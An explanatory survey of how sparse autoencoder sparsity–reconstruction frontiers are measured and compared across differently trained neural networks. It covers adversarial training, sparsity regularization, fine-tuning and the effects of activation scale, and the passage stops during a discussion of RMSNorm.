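# Comparing sparsity–reconstruction frontiers of dictionaries across differently trained models

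## What is a sparsity–reconstruction frontier, and how can it compare two models?

A sparsity–reconstruction frontier is a curve used in interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. It plots how accurately a sparse autoencoder can rebuild a network's internal activity against how many components it uses for each input. Most researchers draw these curves to see which kind of autoencoder works best. Some draw one curve for each of two networks and interpret the gap between the curves to mean that one training method produces internal activity that is easier to break into components.

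### Activations, features and superposition

When a network processes text or an image, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word) or image patch. In Pythia-70M, a small open language model, the activations passed between layers have 512 entries, so each is a vector, or point, in a 512-dimensional space. The network that computes the activations is called the subject model to distinguish it from the autoencoder, which is also a network.

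Interpretability researchers commonly assume that an activation is a sum of features, which are directions in activation space that the subject model uses to represent something. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun", each multiplied by a strength.

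A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. In one experiment, a network had two dimensions for five features. When the features were dense, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Overlap causes interference, in which one active feature looks like slight activity in the features that overlap with it. Interference stays low when features are rare because they seldom occur together.

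Elhage and colleagues called a representation decomposable if it can be described by features whose meaning does not depend on the values of the other features. Frontier comparisons measure only how well sparse sums of directions reconstruct the activations, whether or not anyone understands the directions. From here on, "decomposability" has this narrower meaning.

### The sparse autoencoder

Superposition makes it impossible to read features off the single entries of an activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that searches for the directions instead. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a simple version. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a code $c$:

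$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b)$$

Here $M$ is a matrix and $b$ a vector, both of which training adjusts, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The code usually has more entries than the activation, but most of them are zero for any given input. A decoder then builds the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ by adding up one direction $f_i$ for each entry of the code, weighted by that entry:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

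Each hidden unit is a latent, and the directions $f_i$ together form the dictionary. In this version the $f_i$ are the rows of $M$, but many later autoencoders give the decoder its own matrix. In *Gemma Scope*, which presents more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) prefer "latent" for what the autoencoder has learned and reserve "feature" for what the subject model is supposed to contain. Training does not guarantee that the two coincide.

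Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|c\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The right-hand term penalizes every active latent by adding up the sizes of the code's entries, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Cunningham and colleagues also held each $f_i$ at a fixed length, because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty without making the code sparser, by shrinking the code's entries and lengthening the directions. Other designs control sparsity differently. For example, the TopK autoencoder in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) keeps the $k$ largest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero.

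### The two axes

The horizontal axis of the plot is L0, the mean number of latents active per activation vector. An autoencoder with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 50 uses 50 latents on average to describe each vector, and different vectors can use different latents.

The vertical axis is usually the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) or its complement, the fraction of variance explained (FVE). Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, state the standard definition:

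$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}, \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \mathrm{FVU}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the mean over many activations and $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation, so the denominator is the error of a reconstruction that always returns the mean. That reconstruction has an FVU of 1, and a perfect one has 0. Gao and colleagues report the same kind of ratio as "normalized MSE" (mean squared error).

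The division makes FVU unitless. Multiplying every activation and its reconstruction by ten multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by a hundred, so the ratio doesn't change. But both are sums of squares over all directions, so directions along which activations vary widely count far more than those along which they vary little, regardless of how much each direction matters to the subject model. FVU also doesn't measure how the error affects the rest of the network. A separate measure, splice cost, is the increase in the subject model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

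### How researchers trace the curve

A single trained autoencoder gives one point, defined by its L0 and FVE. To get a curve, researchers train several autoencoders on the same activations and change only the sparsity setting. Raising $\alpha$ reduces the number of active latents but worsens the reconstruction. Lieberum and colleagues did this with the dictionary size fixed. TopK makes the process simpler because $k$ sets the L0 directly.

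Cunningham and colleagues published an early example for language models. They varied $\alpha$ and plotted the average number of active latents against the proportion of variance unexplained, in one case for the first layer's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The trade-off was smooth every time, and they took the lack of a "bump" or "knee" as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts. If every activation were a sum of exactly 20 directions, the error should fall steeply up to an L0 of 20 and hardly at all beyond it. They added that confirming the idea would take many more experiments. That caution seems right, because tokens may differ in how many features they carry, and averaging over them would smooth out a bend. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have since argued that there is a correct L0. They built synthetic activations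 from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and their autoencoder recovered the features at an L0 of 11 but mixed them together at 5 and 18.

The "best" FVE at each L0 on a frontier is the best that a stated family of autoencoders reached with a stated training recipe. Dictionary size has to be stated too, because a larger dictionary makes a low error easier to reach. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with a single active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly, by keeping a separate direction for every possible activation, but would reveal no structure. Training length also matters, and Cunningham's group drew separate curves for different numbers of passes through the data. Dead latents matter too, because they never activate and so waste space in the dictionary. When Gao and colleagues took no measures against them, up to 90% of latents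 were dead and the error was substantially worse.

Even a careful recipe may fall short of the best possible results, because an autoencoder computes its code in one pass through the encoder, whereas an ideal procedure would search for the best code for each activation. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), which studies autoencoders trained on synthetic data with 256 features, warns that theory about ideal solutions may not apply to trained ones. A measured frontier is best treated as a lower bound on the reconstruction quality achievable at each sparsity level, with an unknown gap between the two.

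### Comparing dictionaries and comparing models

A dictionary comparison tests two or more kinds of autoencoder on one subject model. *Aligned Training* (2026), for example, compares a new training method with the standard one on the same layers of two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and at matched L0. In its main experiment, the new method explains more variance at every dictionary size and sparsity level. Both methods use identical activations, so the FVU has the same denominator for both, and the method with the higher FVE also has the smaller absolute error. The best achievable curve is also the same, so any gap must come from the autoencoders and their training.

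The dictionary with the better curve may still not be the better tool. In *SAEBench*, a set of eight evaluations for sparse autoencoders, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) call the curve "necessary but not sufficient" for judging them. But the gap between two curves is clearly a difference in the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

A model comparison turns the arrangement round. The recipe stays fixed and the subject model changes. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained TopK autoencoders with $k$ = 8, 16 and 32 on several versions of ResNet18, an image classifier. The versions differed in how strongly their training had hardened them against adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that fool a classifier. *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares small language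 models trained with and without an extra term that rewards sparse reconstruction, and fits fresh autoencoders to both. (Its vertical axis is splice cost, but the logic is the same.)

Now the activations differ, and with them the variance in the denominator and the best achievable curve. It helps to write the measured FVE of a model as the best achievable value, FVE\*, minus a shortfall $g$ that stands for everything the trained autoencoder missed. For models A and B at the same L0,

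$$\mathrm{FVE}_B - \mathrm{FVE}_A = (\mathrm{FVE}^*_B - \mathrm{FVE}^*_A) - (g_B - g_A)$$

In a dictionary comparison at a fixed dictionary size, the left-hand bracket is zero, and the researcher wants to know the difference in shortfall. In a model comparison, the researcher wants to know the left-hand bracket and has to assume that the difference in shortfall is small. Using the same learning rate, dictionary size and number of training steps for both models does not guarantee this. If these settings suit B's activations but not A's, A will have the larger shortfall, and the plot will look the same as if B were easier to decompose.

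Even if the shortfalls match, one must still assume that a higher achievable curve means what the researcher takes it to mean. Gorton and Lewis use autoencoder loss as a proxy for superposition. They argue that with more superposition, the autoencoder has more features to model in total, more of them are active at once, and the denser packing leads it to confuse one feature with another. These are reasons to expect more superposition to raise the loss, but inferring less superposition from a lower loss also requires assuming that nothing else lowered it. They wrote that they had no hypothesis for what else could, but there are other possible causes. For example, if training added one direction of very large variance to a model's activations, a single latent could capture most of the new variance, raising the FVE while the other features overlapped exactly as before.

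The LessWrong post states a related assumption, that better autoencoder results imply a more interpretable model. It notes that a model could instead score better by packing several features into each latent, but reports no sign of this in the features its experimenters worked with.

The amount of content in the two models also affects the comparison. Gao and colleagues compared subject models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family at $k$ = 32 and found that larger ones needed more latents to reach the same error. The larger models probably represent more, which would lower their curves at a fixed dictionary size. A lower curve therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model was badly trained. Two models of equal size could also differ in this way if one training method made the model discard information that the other kept.

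### Reading the gaps

In an invented example, at an L0 of 32, model A reaches an FVE of 0.80 and model B reaches 0.86. Model A needs an L0 of 55 to reach 0.86.

The vertical gap, the difference in FVE at equal sparsity, is 0.06. It looks larger in terms of unexplained variance, since B's autoencoder leaves 14% unexplained, which is 30% less than the 20% A's leaves. The horizontal gap, the difference in L0 at equal FVE, is 23 latents, or a factor of about 1.7. An analyst who wants to explain 86% of the variance must look at 55 active latents per token in A and 32 in B. The vertical gap tends to shrink towards the right of the plot even when the models differ, because reconstruction becomes trivial as L0 approaches the number of dimensions.

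Measuring the horizontal gap usually requires interpolation, because a trained autoencoder is unlikely to score exactly 0.86. Suppose A's neighbouring points are 0.80 at an L0 of 32 and 0.873 at an L0 of 64. A straight line between them reaches 0.86 at an L0 of about 58. Gao and colleagues interpolated with logarithms on both axes to compare autoencoders at matched L0. Applying that method to A's FVU gives an L0 of 55.

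Neither gap measures the absolute error. Suppose the total variance is 100 in A and 200 in B, and that at an L0 of 32, A's autoencoder leaves 20 units unexplained and B's leaves 28. B then has the better FVE but the larger absolute error. Which of these matters depends on whether an analyst wants B's extra variance explained, which the plot doesn't show.

At an L0 of 100, A reaches 0.91 and B only 0.89, so the curves cross somewhere between 32 and 100, and B is easier to decompose only at low L0. One possible cause is that a few common directions carry much of B's variance, so the first latents explain a great deal, while the rest is spread over many directions and takes many more latents to explain. Training autoencoders only at an L0 of 32 would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion from training them only at 100. Karvonen and colleagues advise anyone testing a new autoencoder to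 train at several sparsities, with L0 between 20 and 200, and this advice applies at least as strongly to comparing models.

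## Which differently trained models have been compared, and what was found?

Few published comparisons of models cover such a range. Most use small networks, often with a single training run of each, and some train autoencoders at only one sparsity setting per model. The training changes tested include extra loss terms that favour sparsity, adversarial training, and fine-tuning for a new task. Delisle and Tan compared a vision model with and without registers (extra input tokens that prevent outlier activations). Other researchers have compared trained models with untrained ones. In most of these studies, the altered model's activations were easier to reconstruct, but several of the altered models had also lost some ability, so there may have been less to reconstruct.

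### Training that favours sparsity

The most direct way to improve a model's curve is to train the model for it. The experimenters behind the LessWrong post did this with a small GPT-2-style model that predicts the text of Shakespeare one character at a time. It has four layers, and its activations have only 64 entries. They placed an autoencoder before and after every layer, five in all, and trained these together with the model. To the model's usual loss, cross-entropy, which measures how badly it predicts the next character, they added the autoencoders' reconstruction and sparsity losses. Training therefore pushed the model towards activations that an autoencoder could rebuild with about 10 active latents. (They divided the reconstruction loss by the size of the activations, because the model could otherwise have reduced it by shrinking them.)

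They then trained new autoencoders on both this "regularized" model and a control model trained without the extra terms. New autoencoders were needed to show whether the model's own weights had changed in a useful way, because an autoencoder trained alongside a model may suit it unusually well. They plotted splice cost against L0, averaging over ten independently trained pairs of models. At an L0 of about 50, the regularized models had the lower average splice cost at all five places. The advantage was consistent across pairs on most layers, but on layer 3 regularization usually helped and occasionally made the result worse.

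They also replaced the activations at all five places at once, so that the error from each layer fed into the next. They plotted the total rise in loss against the number of active latents summed over all layers, and the regularized models again did better overall. This test is closer to what a researcher does when tracing a computation through a whole model.

Ten pairs is good replication for this kind of work. The regularized models had slightly lower cross-entropy, perhaps because the extra terms reduced overfitting to a very small dataset, so a loss of predictive ability doesn't explain the result. Still, an L0 of 50 is not very sparse when activations have only 64 entries. The experimenters also chose the strength of the extra terms to make the effect large and did not study weaker settings. They used one learning rate and training length throughout, though they doubted that tuning these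 would have changed the outcome.

The choice of splice cost for the vertical axis also matters, because splice cost depends on both the accuracy of the reconstruction and the sensitivity of later layers to errors. If regularization made the later layers more tolerant of errors, splice cost would fall even at the same FVE. The experiment is good evidence that a small model can be trained to work better with sparse autoencoders that weren't used in its training, but it doesn't establish how much the model's FVE frontier moved.

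In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) encouraged sparsity during training without using an autoencoder. Their models made each prediction twice, once with every unit active and once with only the $k$ most relevant neurons and attention units in each group. Learned gates chose the units, and the training loss was the sum of the losses on the two predictions. After training, the researchers switched the gates off, leaving a network with the structure of an ordinary transformer. They trained eight such models on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories, two at each of $k$ = 8, 4, 2 and 1. In each pair, one model chose its units layer by layer and the other chose them for the whole network after a preliminary pass. The baseline was an ordinary model of about three million parameters.

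Each model had a sparse autoencoder fitted to the activations after its second-to-last layer. The baseline's autoencoder had an L0 of 7.22, while those of the self-ablating models had L0s between 4.01 and 5.48. Reconstruction was scored from 0 to 1 by how much of the model's behaviour is preserved when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The baseline scored 0.63, and the self-ablating models scored between 0.65 and 0.72.

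Each model has only one data point, but the autoencoders for all eight self-ablating models have fewer active latents (lower L0) and better reconstruction scores than the baseline's. Reconstruction normally improves as L0 rises, so the self-ablating models should have better sparsity–reconstruction frontiers, unless the baseline's autoencoder was poorly trained.

The gain came with worse predictions. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 5.73 in the baseline to between 6.47 and 6.97, an increase of 13% to 22%, so the self-ablating models may simply have represented less about the stories. Stronger pressure, meaning a smaller $k$, also did not produce sparser codes. L0 was 5.48 and 5.33 in the two models with $k$ = 1, compared with 4.9 and 4.01 in the two with $k$ = 4. Self-ablation might help by about the same amount at any $k$, with the rest of the variation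 due to chance, but testing this would require repeated training runs. Ferrao and colleagues warn that the benefits may not carry over to larger models or to text with richer vocabulary and grammar.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is a more interesting test because nobody designed it to help sparse autoencoders, so any improvement in the sparsity–reconstruction frontier would be a side effect.

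Gorton and Lewis used ResNet18 networks that another group had trained on ImageNet. One was trained normally, and the others were trained to withstand changes to the image of up to a fixed size ε, with ε = 1, 3 or 5. Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on the outputs of each network's four main stages, with eight times as many latents as activation dimensions. Because the distribution of activations differed slightly between networks, they standardized each network's activations using its own mean and standard deviation. This gives the networks' activations roughly equal total variance, so mean squared error (MSE) ranks the networks much as FVU would.

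The more robust networks had lower error at all three sparsity levels tested. Error fell steadily from one level of robustness to the next, which makes it less likely that the result was an accident of one training run. But there was only one network at each level of robustness, so the comparison can't show how much the error would vary between networks trained in the same way.

Gorton and Lewis appear to give the wrong activation widths for ResNet18. They state that its four stages produce activations with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 entries, but those are the widths of ResNet50, a larger network. ResNet18's stages have 64, 128, 256 and 512. The mistake may be only in the description, and it wouldn't affect the ranking as long as all the networks had the same architecture. But an L0 of 32 is an eighth of 256 and half of 64, so if the earliest stage had 64 entries, its codes would have been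 hardly sparse at all.

Gorton and Lewis interpret lower error as a sign of less superposition. To support this, they used toy networks that represent 100 known features with 20 hidden units, where they could measure superposition directly. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per hidden unit at a fixed feature sparsity. In a pair of networks they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one. They could not directly measure or manipulate superposition in ResNet18, and they acknowledge that their proxies may not capture everything that changed.

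They also measured how L0 changes with the input. In the last stage, clean images activated 126 latents on average, images altered by a simple one-step attack activated 128, and images altered by a stronger, repeated attack activated 351. In September 2025 they corrected an error in their plotting code that had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images. L0 therefore depends on the inputs as well as the model and the autoencoder, so comparing two models on different inputs could produce a gap unrelated to their training.

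In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) tested the idea on a language model with tighter controls. Elimadi started from one copy of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and continued its training in seven ways, each time using the same billion tokens in the same order. One run used the ordinary loss. The other six added a loss on attacked inputs, made by searching in ten steps for small changes to the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the network's first layer) that made the model predict badly. In the most robust of the models that passed Elimadi's checks, such an attack raised the loss by 0.362, compared with 1.642 in the model trained with the ordinary loss.

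Elimadi then trained three autoencoders for each of the two models, each from a different random start, on the activations entering the eighth block. The autoencoders had 12,288 latents and an average L0 of 32. Mean squared error was 1.1601 for the ordinary model and 1.1293 for the robust model, a reduction of 2.65%. The errors varied by only about 0.002 between random starts, so the gap is small but clear for this pair of models. However, its size depends heavily on how scale is treated. On normalized activations, the loss was 0.0877 for the ordinary model and 0.0768 for the robust model, a reduction of about 12%.

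The three random starts measure variation between autoencoders, not between models. Elimadi partly addresses this by testing the other adversarially trained models and a second pair trained on different text, and reports the same trends in both. Measured without an autoencoder, the variance of the robust models' activations was also more concentrated in a few directions, and increasingly so with stronger adversarial training. This makes it less likely that the autoencoders' training produced the difference between models, but a few dominant directions may account for much of the improvement.

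Another possible explanation for part of the better reconstruction is that the robust model had lost information, which left less to reconstruct. Both models got more than 99% right on a task that involves completing a sentence such as "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom handed the bill to" with the name "Anna". But on a second task, which involves completing a span of years with a later year, the robust model scored 0.442 and the ordinary model scored 0.671. In earlier work that Elimadi cites, robust models represented fewer features than ordinary ones, and most of the features they dropped were easy for an attack to disturb.

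Elimadi also asked whether the robust model was easier to reverse-engineer. On the names task, the robust model had 1,196 latents active at the relevant words, 26% fewer than the ordinary model's 1,612. Elimadi then looked for circuits, small sets of connections that reproduce a behaviour without the rest of the network. This search used the models' own connections, not the autoencoders. The table gives the number of connections, out of 32,491, that each model needed to recover a given share of its behaviour on the names task.

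| Share of behaviour recovered | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Robust model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Recovering at least 90% of the behaviour takes a much smaller circuit in the robust model than in the ordinary one. At 70% the ordinary model needs fewer connections, although Elimadi doesn't regard such an incomplete set as a real circuit. The search tried only certain sizes, so the models may differ even where they appear tied. In this case, a better reconstruction score went along with a simpler mechanism only when the circuit had to be nearly complete.

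### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, asked whether adversarial training reduces superposition and reached a different answer from Gorton and Lewis. They also used a different measure. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer, added up the activity of each latent over many inputs, and divided by the total for all latents. This gives each latent a share $p_i$ of the total activity. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

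$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If four latents have equal shares of the activity, $F$ is 4. If one latent has 70% and three others have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6, because the less active latents count for less. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons in the layer gives the group's measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means the layer holds more effective features than neurons. The group checked the measure on 100 toy networks that each compressed 20 features into 5 neurons. The values from the autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' weights.

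Bereska and colleagues then trained networks of several kinds and sizes to classify images, with different strengths of adversarial training. Adversarial training increased the number of effective features on two-class tasks, up to twice the original number, but tended to reduce it on ten-class tasks, by as much as 60%. Among single-layer networks, those with 8 hidden units lost features regardless of the number of classes, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. The researchers concluded that networks with spare capacity add features that help them resist attacks, while networks without it have to drop some.

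In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, both effects appeared in the same network. The early layers lost up to half of their effective features, and the deepest two stages gained up to four times as many. When the researchers cut the network's width to a quarter, the gain in the deep layers disappeared. They list several patterns they couldn't explain. In some cases, for instance, mild adversarial training increased the number of effective features, but stronger training reduced it to below its starting level.

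They also tested dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. In small networks trained on an artificial logic task, increasing dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to 50%, with the largest reductions in narrow networks. The researchers suggest that dropout makes a network store each feature redundantly across several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features. Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so the networks with fewer features were again less capable.

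These results contradict the claim that adversarial training always reduces superposition. They don't contradict Gorton and Lewis's finding about reconstruction, because $F$ and the frontier measure different things. $F$ describes how evenly the network uses the dictionary over the whole dataset and doesn't include reconstruction error, while L0 describes one activation at a time.

In a hypothetical network A, every activation is one of 1,000 equally common directions. An autoencoder with a latent for each direction reconstructs A perfectly with an L0 of 1, and $F$ is 1,000. In a hypothetical network B, every activation mixes the same 20 independent directions, which are always active and equally strong on average. Reconstructing B perfectly requires an L0 of 20, and $F$ is also 20. Network A has 50 times as many effective features but is far easier to reconstruct sparsely. Adversarial training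 could therefore raise $F$ and improve the frontier at the same time.

It is also possible that both groups are right about superposition. Gorton and Lewis's networks had to sort images into 1,000 classes, while the ResNet-18 that Bereska and colleagues trained had only ten. According to Bereska and colleagues, adversarial training is more likely to remove features when a network of similar size has a harder task. Calculating $F$ and a full frontier for the same networks would be a direct test.

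The $F$ values also have weaknesses. Bereska and colleagues used the same sparsity penalty for all networks in the adversarial experiments, which doesn't guarantee that the autoencoders had the same L0. They warn that poor reconstruction can lower $F$ and that latents with no role in the network's computation can raise it, and they recommend using $F$ only to compare networks, not as a literal number of features.

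### Fine-tuned and untrained models

Fine-tuning is a clearer case of a model's activations becoming easier to reconstruct while losing useful information. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) replaced the part of Gemma 2 2B that predicts the next word with a classifier and trained the model to distinguish AI-generated text from human writing. They then trained two sets of the published Gemma Scope autoencoders further on the same kind of text, one on the original model's activations and the other on the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model's autoencoders had much lower L0 and lower error, even though both sets had first been trained on the original model's activations.

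Dugan and colleagues then built simple detectors from the latents of each set of autoencoders and scored them by AUC, on which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On text like the training data, the detector built from the fine-tuned model scored 99.5 and the one built from the original model scored 97.8. On less familiar text, the fine-tuned model's detector dropped to 83.1, while the original model's scored 95.9. The fine-tuned model itself scored only 85.6 on the less familiar text, so its autoencoders weren't the only cause of the drop.

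A model fine-tuned to answer a single yes-or-no question can probably discard much of the information it needed to predict words. What remains would be simpler and easier to reconstruct, but some of the discarded information would have helped with unfamiliar text. The fine-tuned model looks better if L0 and reconstruction error are the only measures.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) compares Pythia-70M with the same model before training, when its weights were still random. The study's autoencoders explained 80% to 90% of the variance in nearly every part of the model. But the activations of both versions reflected regularities in the text, such as how often each token occurs, and the study found that training had not made the activations more predictable.

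An autoencoder can reconstruct many of a random network's activations by reserving latents for common tokens, even though the network has learned nothing about language. This works because the network still turns each token into a particular vector, and common tokens recur often.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a related failure, in that automated interpretability scores did not separate trained transformers from random ones. The paper also plots explained variance against sparsity for artificial data with features in superposition, and for random data with the same mean and variance but no such features. It repeats the plots after passing both kinds of data through a small random network, and does the same with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. This design can separate sparse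 structure already in the input from structure that a network has added. Comparisons between two trained models usually lack such a control, so a high FVE in both may be due in good part to the text or images they share.

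## What happens to the curves when training changes the scale of activations?

Training can change the overall size of a model's activations without adding or removing features, and some quantities used in frontier comparisons, such as raw reconstruction error, depend on that size. Elimadi's robust language model had 2.65% less raw reconstruction error than the ordinary one, but about 12% less on normalized activations. Adversarial training could explain this difference if it made the activations about 5% larger, since that would raise the raw error by about 11%.

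### Multiplying every activation by a constant

Suppose every activation $x$ becomes $cx$, where $c$ is a positive number. If an autoencoder rebuilt $x$ as $\hat{x}$ from latents $z$, an autoencoder for the new activations can keep the same dictionary, multiply every latent by $c$ and return $c\hat{x}$. Its squared error is $c^2$ times the old one, but FVE doesn't change because it is a ratio, and neither does L0, because nonzero latents stay nonzero. Every point on the old curve can therefore be achieved on the new one, and dividing by $c$ shows the reverse, so the best achievable frontier is the same.

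The sparsity penalty doesn't scale in the same way as the error. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, write the coefficient of the penalty on latent sizes (the L1 penalty) as $\lambda$ and hold every decoder direction at length one. On the scaled activations, the loss becomes

$$\|cx-c\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|cz\|_1=c^2\left(\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\frac{\lambda}{c}\|z\|_1\right)$$

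The factor $c^2$ outside the bracket doesn't change which solution is best, so training on the scaled activations with a penalty of $\lambda$ is equivalent to training on the original ones with $\lambda/c$. Lieberum and colleagues penalize the number of active latents (an L0 penalty) instead of their sizes. That number doesn't grow with $c$, so factoring out $c^2$ leaves a penalty of $\lambda/c^2$.

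Fixing the decoder length prevents the autoencoder from reducing the L1 penalty by shrinking its latent activations and lengthening its decoder directions to compensate. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) advises recording decoder lengths in any comparison. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe another solution, which lets the decoder directions vary in length but multiplies each latent's penalty by the length of its direction. The effective penalty is again $\lambda/c$.

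A TopK autoencoder has no penalty coefficient. Its ideal solution keeps the same $k$ latents and multiplies them by $c$.

| Quantity | Change when activations are multiplied by $c$ | At $c = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Raw squared error | multiplied by $c^2$ | 9 times larger |
| FVE and L0 of the matching solution | none | none |
| L1 coefficient that gives the matching solution | multiplied by $c$ | $3\lambda$ |
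| L0 coefficient that gives the matching solution | multiplied by $c^2$ | $9\lambda$ |
| $k$ in a TopK autoencoder | none | none |

For example, an activation might be the sum of three dictionary directions at right angles, with strengths 5, 2 and 1. With an L1 coefficient of 3, subtracting half the coefficient from each strength and setting negative results to zero gives the best code, which is 3.5, 0.5 and 0. Two latents are active, and 5.5 of the activation's squared length of 30, or 18%, is unexplained. If the activation is tripled, the strengths become 15, 6 and 3. Subtracting 1.5 then leaves all three latents active and only 6.75 of 270, or 2.5%, unexplained. Raising the coefficient to 9 restores the original two active latents and 18% unexplained.

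With a coefficient of 3 for both, the tripled activation has a higher raw error, a much better FVE and a higher L0, although its structure is the same. The fixed penalty puts the two at different points on the same curve, so comparing single points from two models at the same $\lambda$ is unreliable. Sweeping $\lambda$ recovers the curve, but the sweep has to be wide enough. Sweeping an L1 coefficient from 1 to 10 on the tripled activations is equivalent to sweeping it from 0.33 to 3.3 on the originals. With an L0 penalty, the equivalent range is 0.11 to 1.1, which barely overlaps with a sweep from 1 to 10 on the originals.

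When the scale of activations changes, the range of usable L1 penalties can shift substantially. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) trains autoencoders on the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's activations. Before normalization, an L1 coefficient of 0.1 left 2,957 latents active, and coefficients of 5 and 10 left about 14 and 8. After normalization, a coefficient of 0.12 left 53 active and 0.15 left 31. Scale doesn't explain all of the variation, since a coefficient of 0.08 left 43 active, fewer than 0.12 did.

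### What breaks the invariance in practice

The argument so far concerns ideal solutions. The shortfall $g$ of a trained autoencoder can depend on scale even when the ideal curve doesn't.

One reason is the learning rate. Anthropic and Lieberum et al. both train with Adam, which adjusts each parameter's step for the typical size of its gradients, so the steps are about the same size at any activation scale. If the activations are tripled, the ideal encoder has the same weights but biases three times as large, so the biases have to change three times as much with steps of the same size. Anthropic also limits the overall length of the gradient to 1. At matched penalties, tripling the activations multiplies the gradients of the weights by nine, so the limit takes effect more often.

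Unlike random starting weights and zero biases, starting thresholds are tied to a particular activation scale. The JumpReLU autoencoders in Gemma Scope set a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and every threshold starts at 0.001. If the activations are three times larger, this is equivalent to starting at a third of that threshold on the original activations. A later recipe in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread stores the logarithm of each threshold, so tripling the activations only adds about 1.1 to the ideal stored value.

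JumpReLU training also has a bandwidth, which sets how close a latent must be to its threshold to affect the threshold's gradient. Lieberum and colleagues found that too wide a bandwidth gives good sparsity but worse reconstruction, while too narrow a bandwidth makes the gradient too noisy to train the thresholds, so the codes aren't sparse. A bandwidth of 0.001 worked well for activations with a mean squared norm of 1. On activations three times larger, the same setting is effectively a third as wide. A change in scale could therefore move a model's points off its best curve, and sweeping $\lambda$ alone wouldn't correct this.

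*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sweeps the learning rate as well as $\lambda$ in every setting. This takes more compute, but it makes it more likely that the dictionary for each set of activations is trained well. Small horizontal gaps between the curves still call for caution, because Anthropic reports cases in which training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and L1 by less than 1% but reduced L0 by 30%.

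Scale matters more when one model's autoencoder is reused on another model, because its thresholds and biases stay fixed. If a latent's input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it exceeds a threshold of 2 about 2% of the time. If the standard deviation triples, it exceeds the threshold about 25% of the time. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with a simplified model of language models trained repeatedly on their own output. In that model, each round adds the same amount of variance in every direction. The best directions for a linear autoencoder stay the same, but more components cross a fixed threshold.

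Unlike rescaling, adding equal variance to every direction can make activations harder to compress. If two directions have variances of 9 and 1, keeping the larger one explains 90% of the variance. Adding 10 to both variances reduces this to 63%, although the dictionary is still the best of its size.

### When a regularizer rewards shrinking

Scale can also change because the training loss rewards it. In most transformers, information passes between layers through the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. Each part of a layer normalizes the total before using it. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, give the formula for a common method, RMSNorm:

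$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}\odot g$$

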